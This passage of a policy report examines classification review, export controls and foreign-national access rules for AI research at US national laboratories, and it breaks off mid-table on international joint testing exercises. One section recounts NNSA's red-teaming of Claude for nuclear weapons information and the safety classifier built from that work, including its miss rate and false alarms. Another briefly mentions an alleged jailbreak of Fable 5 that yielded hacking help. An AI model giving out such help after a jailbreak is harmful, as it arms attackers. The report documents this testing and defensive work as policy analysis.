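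If the paper passes review, the department wants the public to have it "immediately", which the August order defines to mean as soon as practicable after publication. If the paper is classified, it can still reach colleagues with clearance. OSTI's *About Classified & UCNI STI* (2024) describes a closed collection, run by the department's scientific information office, that accepts reports up to the Secret level.

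#### What about the model itself?

If a scientist wants to release a model along with a paper, someone has to review the model's weights too. Sinkula's handbook defines a "document" as any record of information in any form, which would include a file of weights. Weights are harder to review than a paper because nobody can read them line by line. The reviewer would have to rely on knowing what was in the training data and on sampling the model's outputs, and a sample can miss classified information.

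The problem is easier to catch before training. Under the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), staff consult the department's lawyers if a model needs training data with any protective marking. This consultation does not address secrets the model derives from unmarked data.

### How can an author contest a decision?

The department's classification order sets deadlines for answering a challenge, but its review requirements set none for the first review. An author who disagrees can argue informally with the classifier and then with the laboratory's Classification Office. Any employee can also skip both steps and write to the director of the department's Office of Classification, who must respond within 60 days. The order forbids retaliation.

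An employee who loses a classification challenge can appeal to a more senior department official. For most kinds of classified information, the employee can then go to an interagency appeals panel if the official denies the appeal or doesn't answer within 90 days. The panel can't hear appeals about nuclear-weapons information, so the department itself makes the final decision on those, and the order sets no deadline for it.

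Two rounds of review can take five months even when everyone meets their deadlines. That delay is a nuisance for a paper on reactor corrosion, but it may make the results of a paper comparing current AI models obsolete.

### Information that is secret from the start

Most information becomes classified when an authorised official decides that its release could damage national security. Restricted Data, a category defined by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, is instead classified from the moment it exists until officials declassify it. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The category is very broad, but the Department of Energy has declassified a great deal of it, including much of what civilian reactors need.

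| | Restricted Data | National security information |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Executive order |
| What makes it classified? | The law itself | An authorised official's decision |
| Must the government own, produce or control it? | Not under the Act's definition | Yes |
| When does it expire? | Only when officials declassify it | Usually on a date or event marked on the document |
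| Can an outside panel hear an employee's appeal? | No | Yes |

The third row matters most for AI. Suppose a company's chatbot, trained only on public text, correctly works out a classified detail of a warhead. On the government's reading of the Act, that detail is Restricted Data even though nobody leaked it. The department has applied the law to private inventions before. In 2001 it classified information about a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed.

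Output from a model running on a classified computer creates a more routine problem. The classification order requires a derivative classifier to review anything printed from such a system, with a few exceptions. One exception covers programs "verified to produce consistent output", which excludes a chatbot that answers the same question differently each time. A scientist can instead mark a printout as a working paper at the highest classification level it might contain. This is safe, but a harmless summary may stay marked Secret until someone has time to review it.

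A test question can be secret too, for example if it tells readers that a particular component exists and fails at a certain temperature.

A chatbot's test score can reveal classified information. The department forbids people with clearances to confirm or deny the accuracy of classified information that appears in public. If a laboratory publishes a question about weapon design and reports that a certain chatbot answered it correctly, anyone can put the question to the chatbot and know that the US government considers the answer correct. Sinkula describes a similar rule for foreign weapons programmes: if American experts use Restricted Data to judge whether a report is credible, their judgement is also Restricted Data.

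Publishing only a total score, such as 61 out of 100, reveals far less than publishing the questions. Testers who want to publish something should therefore think about total scores before writing the questions.

### The *Progressive* case

The best-known court test of this doctrine came in 1979 and ended without a final ruling. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data no matter how Morland had obtained it.

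In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, sided with the government and blocked publication. Warren accepted that much of the material was public but found that some of the article's key concepts were not. While *The Progressive* appealed, a researcher on its side found a report with sensitive weapon details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

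The appeals court never ruled on whether the government can constitutionally suppress nuclear information that a private person works out independently. That leaves one district court's decision in the government's favour, which other courts don't have to follow. An AI company whose model produced Restricted Data could make Morland's argument and might win.

The case also shows how little an injunction can do, because the government could stop one magazine without stopping a second amateur from reaching the same conclusions. A capable chatbot available to millions of people would make that problem much worse.

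### How do harmless facts add up to a secret?

Unclassified facts can become classified together in two ways. One is *association*, in which a few facts combine into a secret statement. In an invented example, one public document reveals that Building 6 at a weapons plant handles only a certain rare metal, and another mentions that parts for a particular warhead pass through Building 6. Either document is harmless alone, but a paper that cites both reveals what the warhead contains. The classifier looks for a topic in the classification guide that covers the combined statement, so authors can't avoid the rule by splitting a classified fact into unclassified pieces.

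Under *compilation*, a large collection becomes classified because of how someone selected or arranged its contents, or because it is unusually complete. An AI test could easily qualify. For example, weapon designers might pick 500 questions from ordinary physics textbooks to find out whether a chatbot could help build a bomb. Every question is already in a library, but the selection would show which parts of physics matter for building one. An ordinary classifier can classify the set only if a classification guide has a topic that covers it or, if the subject is Restricted Data, if the director of the Office of Classification has decided that it is classified.

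Language models make classified associations harder to control because they routinely combine facts from different documents. Sinkula warns that someone can accidentally create a classified association by adding a comment to a harmless email. An AI assistant with access to a laboratory's whole unclassified archive could do the same in any answer, even if reviewers had correctly cleared every document in the archive.

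### How did Anthropic build a nuclear classifier without the secrets?

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would give out dangerous nuclear information, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet. This allowed the NNSA to help a private company without sharing the agency's secrets. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

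After a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA began building a classifier, which here means software that labels conversations, not a person who reviews documents. Anthropic described the process in August 2025. NNSA used what it had learned to list warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic turned the list into software and tested it on prompts it had generated. NNSA then checked whether the labels were correct, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the cycle.

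The prompts were artificial because NNSA couldn't show Anthropic classified examples and Anthropic didn't want to show the government its users' conversations. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The arrangement probably worked because NNSA only had to confirm that a conversation was worrying, which reveals much less than confirming that a bomb design would work. This is roughly like a spam filter, which can learn to recognise fraud without learning how to commit it.

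| Published | Not published |
|---|---|
| That the tests took place, and on which early models | What the testers got Claude to reveal |
| How the two sides built the classifier | The list of warning signs |
| Overall results on artificial prompts | The prompts themselves |
| One type of false alarm in real use | Error rates in real use |

The published results are less impressive than they look. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported 96% accuracy. According to Anthropic's post, the software caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. If every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, 11 of them missed, and only about 81 harmless ones.

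Real conversations are almost all harmless, so the false-alarm rate matters most, and 81 prompts are too few to measure it well. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be nearly 4%. Anthropic found false alarms once it used the classifier on a share of real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, cleared those conversations. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

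The missing information about Claude is a bigger gap, because the post describes how well a filter works but not how dangerous the unfiltered model was. NNSA and Anthropic have good reasons to keep the transcripts secret, and perhaps also the scores on individual questions. It is harder to see why they couldn't give a general verdict, such as whether the model helped a novice more than a search engine would, although even that might draw on Restricted Data, in which case only the department could release it.

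Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The most useful part for them is probably deciding early what form of the classified information a company may see. If NNSA had written its warning signs at the Top Secret level and tried to remove the classified details afterwards, the project would probably have taken much longer.

### What does the Genesis Mission require?

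President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directed the energy secretary to build a shared platform from the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and to try to demonstrate a first working version within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

The order's security terms mostly apply existing rules to the new platform. The secretary must

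- run it in line with classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity requirements;
- vet outside users to "the highest standards";
- hold outside partners to uniform rules on access to data, including classification, privacy and export-control rules;
- write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and set policies on trade secrets and who owns inventions.

The order doesn't create a faster route to publication for AI papers or relax the rules on Restricted Data. It couldn't have changed the Atomic Energy Act. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, points out in its commentary that an executive order can't supply new legal authority. The order mentions publications only as something the secretary must report to the president each year.

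The mission could still make classification review much harder. The White House wants to train AI models on the government's scientific datasets, which it describes as the largest such collection in the world. This is the compilation problem on a very large scale, since a model trained on decades of unclassified results in materials science, chemistry and physics might connect facts that no single reviewer ever saw together. The order's requirement that the secretary plan for tracking the origin of the first datasets may help, because a reviewer who knows where a model's training data came from has a better chance of guessing what the model might reveal.

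### Does the process restrict too much?

The rules favor secrecy in several ways. When two guides conflict, the classifier follows the stricter one until someone resolves it. When nobody is sure of the right level, the document gets the highest one it might need. One person can classify a document, but fully declassifying it usually takes two reviewers. A classifier may be fired or prosecuted for negligently releasing a secret, but will probably face no penalty for withholding a harmless paragraph.

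Officially, that last difference shouldn't exist. Sinkula's handbook counts classifying a document at too high a level as misclassification, and the department protects classifiers who interpret the guides reasonably. In practice, though, a leak harms more people and gets more publicity than an unnecessary deletion, which annoys only the author.

There is little evidence of actual harm. In 1995 a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the Department of Energy's classification policy urged the department to protect fewer things more strictly, but that was long before modern AI. *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents*, from the department's Office of Inspector General, concerns an anonymous complaint that a Los Alamos employee had impersonated a classifier for over a year. The complainant cited as an example a document that the employee had marked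 as controlled nuclear information. The inspector general made four recommendations to keep unauthorised people from doing reviews. The report is evidence of weak supervision, but it doesn't establish that reviewers withhold too much.

No published figures show how many AI papers the laboratories delay, cut or block. The department's order requires offices and contractors with classification programmes to check a sample of classified and unclassified documents every year and count the errors in each direction. Publishing the totals for AI-related documents could do a lot to settle the matter and would reveal no secrets. If reviewers overclassify ten documents for every one they underclassify, the critics are probably right.

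The laboratories have a reasonable argument for caution, because they can publish a wrongly withheld paper later but can't recall one released by mistake. The law also bars officials from reclassifying Restricted Data once they have properly declassified it. Mistaken releases do happen, as the report on the Los Alamos library shelf in 1979 shows.

National laboratories can point out that most of their research never goes through the strictest checks. Los Alamos has a list of unclassified subjects, and Fermilab's contract doesn't include the order on identifying classified information. An AI researcher who studies particle collisions therefore has much less reason to object to classification review than one who studies plutonium.

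Scientists at the laboratories also have a written protection that the Commerce Department's new integrity order lacks. The Department of Energy's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), another of the orders of 5 August, bans suppressing findings and specifically forbids staff to "use classification to suppress scientific results". But the Energy Department's integrity official can offer only "advice or facilitation", so even an author with a strong case may have nobody who can order the paper's release.

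The complaint about excessive secrecy is most convincing for AI evaluations. Weapon designs change slowly, and a secret from 1960 can still be dangerous, so waiting does the public little harm. An AI score loses much of its value within months, and a total score on unpublished questions usually reveals little about weapons. The department could ask its Office of Classification to write a guide topic for such scores in advance. Classifiers could then check drafts against it instead of sending each one to headquarters.

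## How do export controls apply to AI research at US national laboratories?

Even after a paper passes classification review, export controls can restrict the code, model weights and conversations behind it. They mostly affect who may work on a project before its results are public, which matters because the laboratories employ thousands of foreign citizens.

### What counts as an export?

Mailing a hard drive to Paris or emailing its contents there is an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), a section of the Commerce Department's rules, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Boston College's *Key Definitions* warns researchers that they can release it in a demonstration, a spoken briefing or a site visit.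 Giving a foreign colleague in the United States object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, isn't a deemed export, though sending it abroad is still an export.

The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a German citizen on a work visa reads controlled source code in Tennessee, the laboratory has exported it to Germany. The laboratory needs a licence if it would need one to send the code to Germany.

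The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that US permanent residents (green-card holders) are exempt from the deemed export rule. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also lists "protected individuals" as exempt, a legal category that includes refugees and people granted asylum.

### Which rules does a laboratory check?

A laboratory has to consider three sets of rules, each run by a different department.

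| Rules | Department | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Commerce | Commercial technology, including "dual-use" technology with both civilian and military uses |
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations | State | Weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, and training foreigners to design or make them |
| 10 CFR Part 810 | Energy | Unclassified nuclear technology and assistance |

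Most AI projects raise questions only under the Commerce rules. The arms rules would apply to a model built to guide missiles, and they are much stricter. According to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, nearly everything on the Munitions List needs a licence, and the State Department generally refuses licences for countries under a US arms embargo. Part 810 could apply to a model that helps engineers design nuclear reactors. It does not cover public information, the results of fundamental research or transfers to permanent residents, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*.

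The Commerce and State departments use different rules to determine a person's nationality. Suppose an engineer was born an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian citizen and now works at a US laboratory on a visa. The engineer is Canadian under the Commerce rules, but also Iranian under the State Department's arms rules, which count every citizenship a person has ever held. A laboratory that checked only the engineer's current passport could break the law without realizing it.

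### Where does the exclusion for research come from?

The Commerce rules exclude fundamental research. The bureau's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". If the researchers intend to publish the resulting technology or software, the Commerce rules don't prevent a laboratory from presenting it at an open seminar, because the rules don't apply to it even before publication.

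The idea goes back to the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. The panel found that the Soviets were getting a lot of it, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little. President Ronald Reagan responded in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If the government needed to control federally funded research at a university or laboratory, it was supposed to classify the research, preferably before awarding the money.

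The directive therefore largely divides research into classified and unrestricted work. But its last sentence makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export-control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole, probably this exception. The Defense Department has reaffirmed the policy at least twice since, most recently in a memo by Under Secretary Ashton Carter that the Federation of American Scientists described as nearly identical to one from 2008. These repeated reaffirmations suggest that not everyone follows the directive.

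### When does review create a control?

The exclusion lasts only as long as researchers are "free to publish" their results "without restriction". Most research goes through some kind of review first, so the rule sets out which kinds are harmless:

- a patent review, done "solely to ensure that publication would not compromise patent rights", that causes "no more than a temporary delay";
- a sponsor's review, done "solely" to check that the paper won't "inadvertently divulge proprietary information" from the sponsor;
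- a review of work by a federal agency's own scientists, or those of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), "within any appropriate system devised by the agency or the FFRDC".

Nearly all the Energy Department's laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, so they can put their own papers through classification review without losing the fundamental research exclusion from export controls. NIST can do the same with CAISI's reports because it is a federal agency.

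Research stops being fundamental if a sponsor will use its review to consider withholding the results, according to guidance from the University of California. The export control rule also gives examples of government controls that keep research from being fundamental until the researchers have satisfied them: prepublication review with a "right to withhold permission for publication", limits on showing drafts to foreigners, and "restrictions on participation of non-U.S. citizens". A general reminder that the government may classify information doesn't count as one of these controls.

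The legal status of code can depend on whether a laboratory has agreed to let someone else block its publication. Suppose two laboratories write the same program for filtering dangerous chemistry questions out of training data. The first plans to post it online, while the second has accepted money from a company that has the right to block publication. The first laboratory's code is fundamental research, so a visiting Brazilian student can read it freely. The second laboratory has to check the export rules before showing the student its copy. If the company later gives up its veto, the second laboratory's code becomes fundamental research too.

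A laboratory's own decision to keep a result restricted or proprietary can also make that result subject to the Commerce rules, even if no sponsor asked for secrecy. Evaluators who keep their test questions private therefore give up the exclusion for those questions.

Research that loses the exclusion doesn't necessarily need a licence. The laboratory has to look the technology up on Commerce's control list and consider the person's country and the intended use. Most unlisted technology can go to citizens of most countries without a licence. The usual burden is the checking itself, though a cautious manager sometimes finds it easier to leave the foreign colleague out.

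University partners are in a worse position than the laboratories because the third kind of harmless review covers only an agency's or FFRDC's own scientists. A university that accepts a contract letting a laboratory veto its papers can lose the exclusion, even though the same review wouldn't affect the laboratory's staff. Clauses about foreign researchers can cause the same problem. From late 2017 until December 2019, according to Berkeley Lab, the Energy Department didn't require universities doing fundamental research to get approval for foreign researchers who didn't enter its sites. After the department revoked this exemption, some of its offices and laboratories began putting clauses on foreign access into all their contracts and grants. A clause that requires approval for each foreign participant looks much like a restriction on participation.

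Under this rule, work on a model that a developer lends to CAISI can still count as fundamental research if the developer is the sponsor and may only strike out trade secrets that it supplied. It probably can't if the developer may block publication of the scores. The terms of the lending agreements are secret, so outsiders can't tell which applies.

### Are model weights controlled?

President Biden's Commerce Department tried to control weights directly with its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

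In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described this as a non-enforcement policy, not a repeal. The distinction matters a little because an administration can end a non-enforcement policy much faster than it can write a new rule.

That same month the department instead controlled two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", which requires one company to get a licence for something other companies may export freely. The letter applied to every foreign person in the world. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to a company statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users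 from American ones at short notice, so it cut off access for everyone.

#### What was the legal basis?

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Commerce rules, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

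Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's lawyers give several reasons for this view. The diffusion rule had covered weights, while the letter seemed to cover the model itself. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter also barred Canadians and Britons. Commerce treated use of a model over the internet as a release of technology, although users don't receive the weights or source code that way.

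The last point is the weakest part of the government's case. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had it. In the government's favour, foreign intelligence services would certainly want the hacking skills that the alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 gave users.

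Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The court may never have to rule on the main question, because Commerce soon lifted the licence requirement. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

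Even so, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that many AI and cybersecurity specialists never understood what made these two models uniquely risky.

#### Where does that leave weights now?

As of early December 2026, Commerce does not appear to be enforcing a general control on model weights. Open weights are outside the rules because posting software or technology on a public website counts as publishing it under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Closed weights lack that protection, and Commerce could send another letter at any time. Mayer Brown suggests a better approach, in which the department would add a technical definition of the models that worry it to a public, temporary control list. Laboratories would then know in advance which models to keep from foreign staff.

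If Commerce returned to the theory behind the June letter, the effect on laboratories could be large, because every foreign scientist who typed a question into a controlled model would be receiving an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

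### A foreign postdoc joins an AI project

Suppose a Chinese citizen with a new doctorate in machine learning joins Berkeley Lab on a work visa. The project consists of code for training models, the weights of some unreleased models, and an evaluation of how well those models can hack.

The first question in Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) is whether the authors, sponsors and government agencies all intend to publish without restriction. The second is whether the money comes from the Defense Department, another military or intelligence agency, or a defence contractor. The next questions cover confidential material, nondisclosure agreements, "Official Use Only" markings and restrictions on foreign nationals.

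| What the postdoc would see | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training code that the laboratory plans to post online | No | Fundamental research |
| Training code containing a company's confidential parts | Probably not | Subject to the Commerce rules, but ordinary training code is unlikely to be on the control list |
| Weights of the laboratory's own model, awaiting release | No | Fundamental research |
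| Weights that a developer lent in confidence | Not at present | Subject to the rules, but Commerce enforces no general control on weights |
| Methods and scores meant for a paper on the hacking evaluation | No | Fundamental research |
| Working attack tools that the laboratory will keep secret | Quite possibly | Commerce controls some technology for breaking into computers |
| Tools built for a military hacking project | Probably yes | The arms rules may apply, and the State Department would almost certainly refuse |

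The table oversimplifies the case of the borrowed weights. The exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, not controlled technology used in it, so the laboratory can't exempt a developer's weights from the controls by planning to publish a paper about them. If the model had been Mythos 5 and the date 20 June 2026, the postdoc would have needed a licence. It is also debatable whether weights are "technology" at all. They are numbers that a computer runs and people can't read, rather like object code. If a court accepted that comparison, giving them to a foreign colleague in the United States wouldn't be a deemed export.

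If the team finds that the laboratory's own model is alarmingly good at hacking and decides not to release it, the weights become subject to the Commerce rules from that decision on. The postdoc could then, in principle, need permission to access a model they may have trained. Under today's rules, they would probably still not need a licence, but someone would have to check.

The attack tools are the item most likely to need a licence. The Commerce Department's control list includes some software and know-how for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. There are exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, so a laboratory could involve the postdoc more freely in telling a company about a flaw than in storing exploits for future tests.

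If the postdoc had a green card, none of these licence questions would arise.

### The laboratories' own rules on foreigners

A foreign postdoc who needs no export licence still needs approval to start work at a Department of Energy laboratory. The department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated 31 March, requires approval before foreigners can access its sites, information and technologies, even for work with no classified content. The order defines foreigners more broadly than the Commerce Department does. Berkeley Lab, for example, tells its staff that green-card holders count as foreign nationals until they become citizens.

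The Energy Department's order also applies the strictest rule that fits any of a person's countries, so it probably treats the Iranian-born Canadian engineer as Iranian, even though the Commerce rules treat the engineer as Canadian.

The next step depends on the research subject. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* includes anything under export control, any area that the Department of Energy's Science and Technology Risk Matrix lists as restricted, and some categories of controlled unclassified information, including information about computer vulnerabilities. An evaluation of an AI's hacking ability could easily fall in the last category, even if the team plans to publish the scores.

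China is a "country of risk" under the order. If the postdoc's project is in a restricted area, the application goes through these steps:

1. The laboratory and the Energy Department's local office compare the project with the matrix. If the head of the local office doesn't agree to proceed, the application ends there.
2. Someone writes a justification explaining how the access benefits the United States.
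3. The department's counterintelligence office carries out enhanced vetting, including checks of government records.
4. Senior officials at headquarters review the case, and an under secretary or a delegate decides.

Approval lasts at most two years. Because outsiders can't see the matrix's restricted topics, a candidate may not know which procedure applies.

The order has two gaps. First, it doesn't require approval for information that is already public, or that the laboratory has documented as intended for publication, provided the subject isn't sensitive. A team that writes down its plan to publish at the start will therefore have an easier time under both the export rules and the access order. Second, at laboratories outside the nuclear-weapons complex, foreigners who work at user facilities under a user agreement don't go through the extra review based on the matrix. User facilities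 are large instruments, including several supercomputers, that laboratories share with outside scientists. A visiting Chinese scientist could therefore train a model on the laboratory's supercomputer with less scrutiny than a Chinese employee would face for the same work.

Since 15 April 2025, Congress has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the three nuclear-weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The energy secretary or the head of the nuclear-weapons agency can waive the ban case by case, but must certify to Congress that the visit serves national security. Ambrose (2024) reported that the ban wouldn't apply to US permanent residents, though the order's section on the ban doesn't repeat that exemption.

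The Washington Times (2025) described a later version, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, as keeping these countries' citizens out of "Energy facilities" generally. The codified text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covers only facilities that support the nuclear-weapons agency at its laboratories and production plants, and at sites that work on naval reactors, so it doesn't cover Berkeley Lab.

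### How much delay do these rules cause?

Berkeley Lab's advice to its staff, updated in August 2026, is the best public evidence. Reviews for people from countries on the Department of Energy's sensitive list take nearly all of the 60 days the laboratory allows, and nobody can speed them up. The laboratory tells managers to add 60 days to their recruitment timelines. Before late 2025, more of these reviews could happen after a person had started work.

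An on-site job interview counts as a visit and needs its own approval, so the laboratory suggests interviewing by video first. Each later visit needs a new application. Employees are reviewed again every two years and lose their jobs if they fail. Staff from countries of risk can't host visitors from any country on the sensitive list, which the laboratory says "may impact your collaborations". People from other countries don't have to wait for approval, but processing their paperwork can take about 21 days.

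A sixty-day wait for approval is tolerable in a three-year study of battery materials, but too long for a test of an unreleased AI model that the developer plans to launch within weeks. A laboratory asked to help CAISI at short notice would therefore have to use people it had already approved, most of whom will be American citizens.

There is much less evidence about lost hires. Berkeley Lab acknowledges that slow interviews are a problem in "a competitive hiring environment", but it does not say how many candidates gave up or how many the department rejected. No public data separate AI researchers from others. Some candidates have probably taken faster offers from technology companies, but the number is unknown.

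NIST has also been tightening its own criteria. AIP's *The Week of Feb 23, 2026* (2026) reported that Democrats on the House science committee thought the reported changes "radically overstep" what research security requires. They had asked for details in January and received no answer by their deadline. NIST called the change a proposed update in line with a presidential memo. The new criteria could affect whom CAISI can bring in to test models.

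### The case for tighter control

Senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah, both Republicans, think the rules are still too loose. According to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, they cited Energy Department figures for fiscal 2025: about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The senators called this a "systemic exposure" of the laboratories and asked whether any of these people could reach export-controlled technology. They have proposed the GATE Act, which would restrict access by citizens of adversary countries.

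The figures count people with access, not thefts. As reported, the letter doesn't state how many of the 2,100 employees work on anything sensitive or how many thefts the laboratories have found. A Chinese astronomer at a particle-physics laboratory counts the same in the total as a Chinese AI researcher at Oak Ridge.

The senators' better argument is that China's National Intelligence Law, as they read it, requires Chinese citizens to help the country's intelligence services when asked. Vetting can reveal a candidate's past links to the Chinese army, but it can't predict whether officials will later put pressure on the candidate's parents. If this risk is serious, vetting isn't enough, but neither is a ban based on citizenship, because officials can threaten an American citizen's relatives just as easily.

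Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that risk-based vetting would let American AI companies keep hiring the best foreign researchers without endangering national security. The Biden administration made a similar point about the laboratories in June 2024, when it opposed an early version of the ban because the sites already screened their visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024). The current administration's August 2026 science strategy calls for new ways to protect research but also for "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent", according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026), which notes that this departs from the administration's earlier complaint that such talent undercuts American workers.

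The case for export controls is strongest for material that a laboratory will never publish. Keeping a Chinese postdoc away from training code that will be released in a few months protects the code only until then, and the project loses a programmer. Controls are easier to justify for attack tools and the weights of a dangerous model, which someone can copy in minutes and which stay valuable as long as they are secret. Yet the Energy Department's access rules can delay a postdoc for 60 days over either kind of work, while the Commerce Department, which could distinguish between them, enforces no general rule on model weights.

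## How do other governments publish, and what do institutes share with each other?

UK AISI and CAISI need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The law gives the European Union the right to test models but requires it to keep much of what it learns confidential. Most other governments have little access and depend on what Britain and the United States share with them.

### What may the European Commission publish?

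Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is following the rules, or when the office is investigating risks that could spread across the EU. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and bring in outside experts. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

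Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone helping them to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. They must protect, among other things, trade secrets, investigations, national security and classified information.

The Commission must publish a list of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", leaving out any trade secrets. The list identifies the models that face the strictest rules but doesn't include their test results, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish evaluations.

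It doesn't forbid publication either. The Commission publishes its decisions in competition cases with the business secrets removed, and it could do the same with an AI evaluation. It couldn't publish a description of how a developer's filters work. A score from the office's own tests is harder to classify, for the same reason it is under American freedom-of-information law.

The Commission can publish an unflattering report without risking its access. But regulators have other reasons to delay publication, since publishing early could damage an investigation, and a company is entitled to respond before the Commission fines it. The first detailed results may therefore come out with a formal decision, long after the model's launch. The Commission doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of any model in the first four months.

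Germany is building a separate institute, partly because national security remains each member state's responsibility. Its National Security Council approved the plan on 8 June 2026, and the institute has started work in Berlin, drawing on two existing agencies. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that both agencies are also regulators. One of them helps enforce the AI Act and can ask the Commission to act against a developer, so a company might hesitate to share an unreleased model with the institute. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could give the regulators only findings that don't concern a particular developer.

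The German government has said the institute won't regulate. It also plans a "structured transfer" of security findings to business and civil society, which may not mean publishing them.

### What did the joint testing exercises publish?

The institutes' international network first met in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run at least three joint testing exercises.

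| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, with partners including Japan, Kenya and the EU | Safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages |
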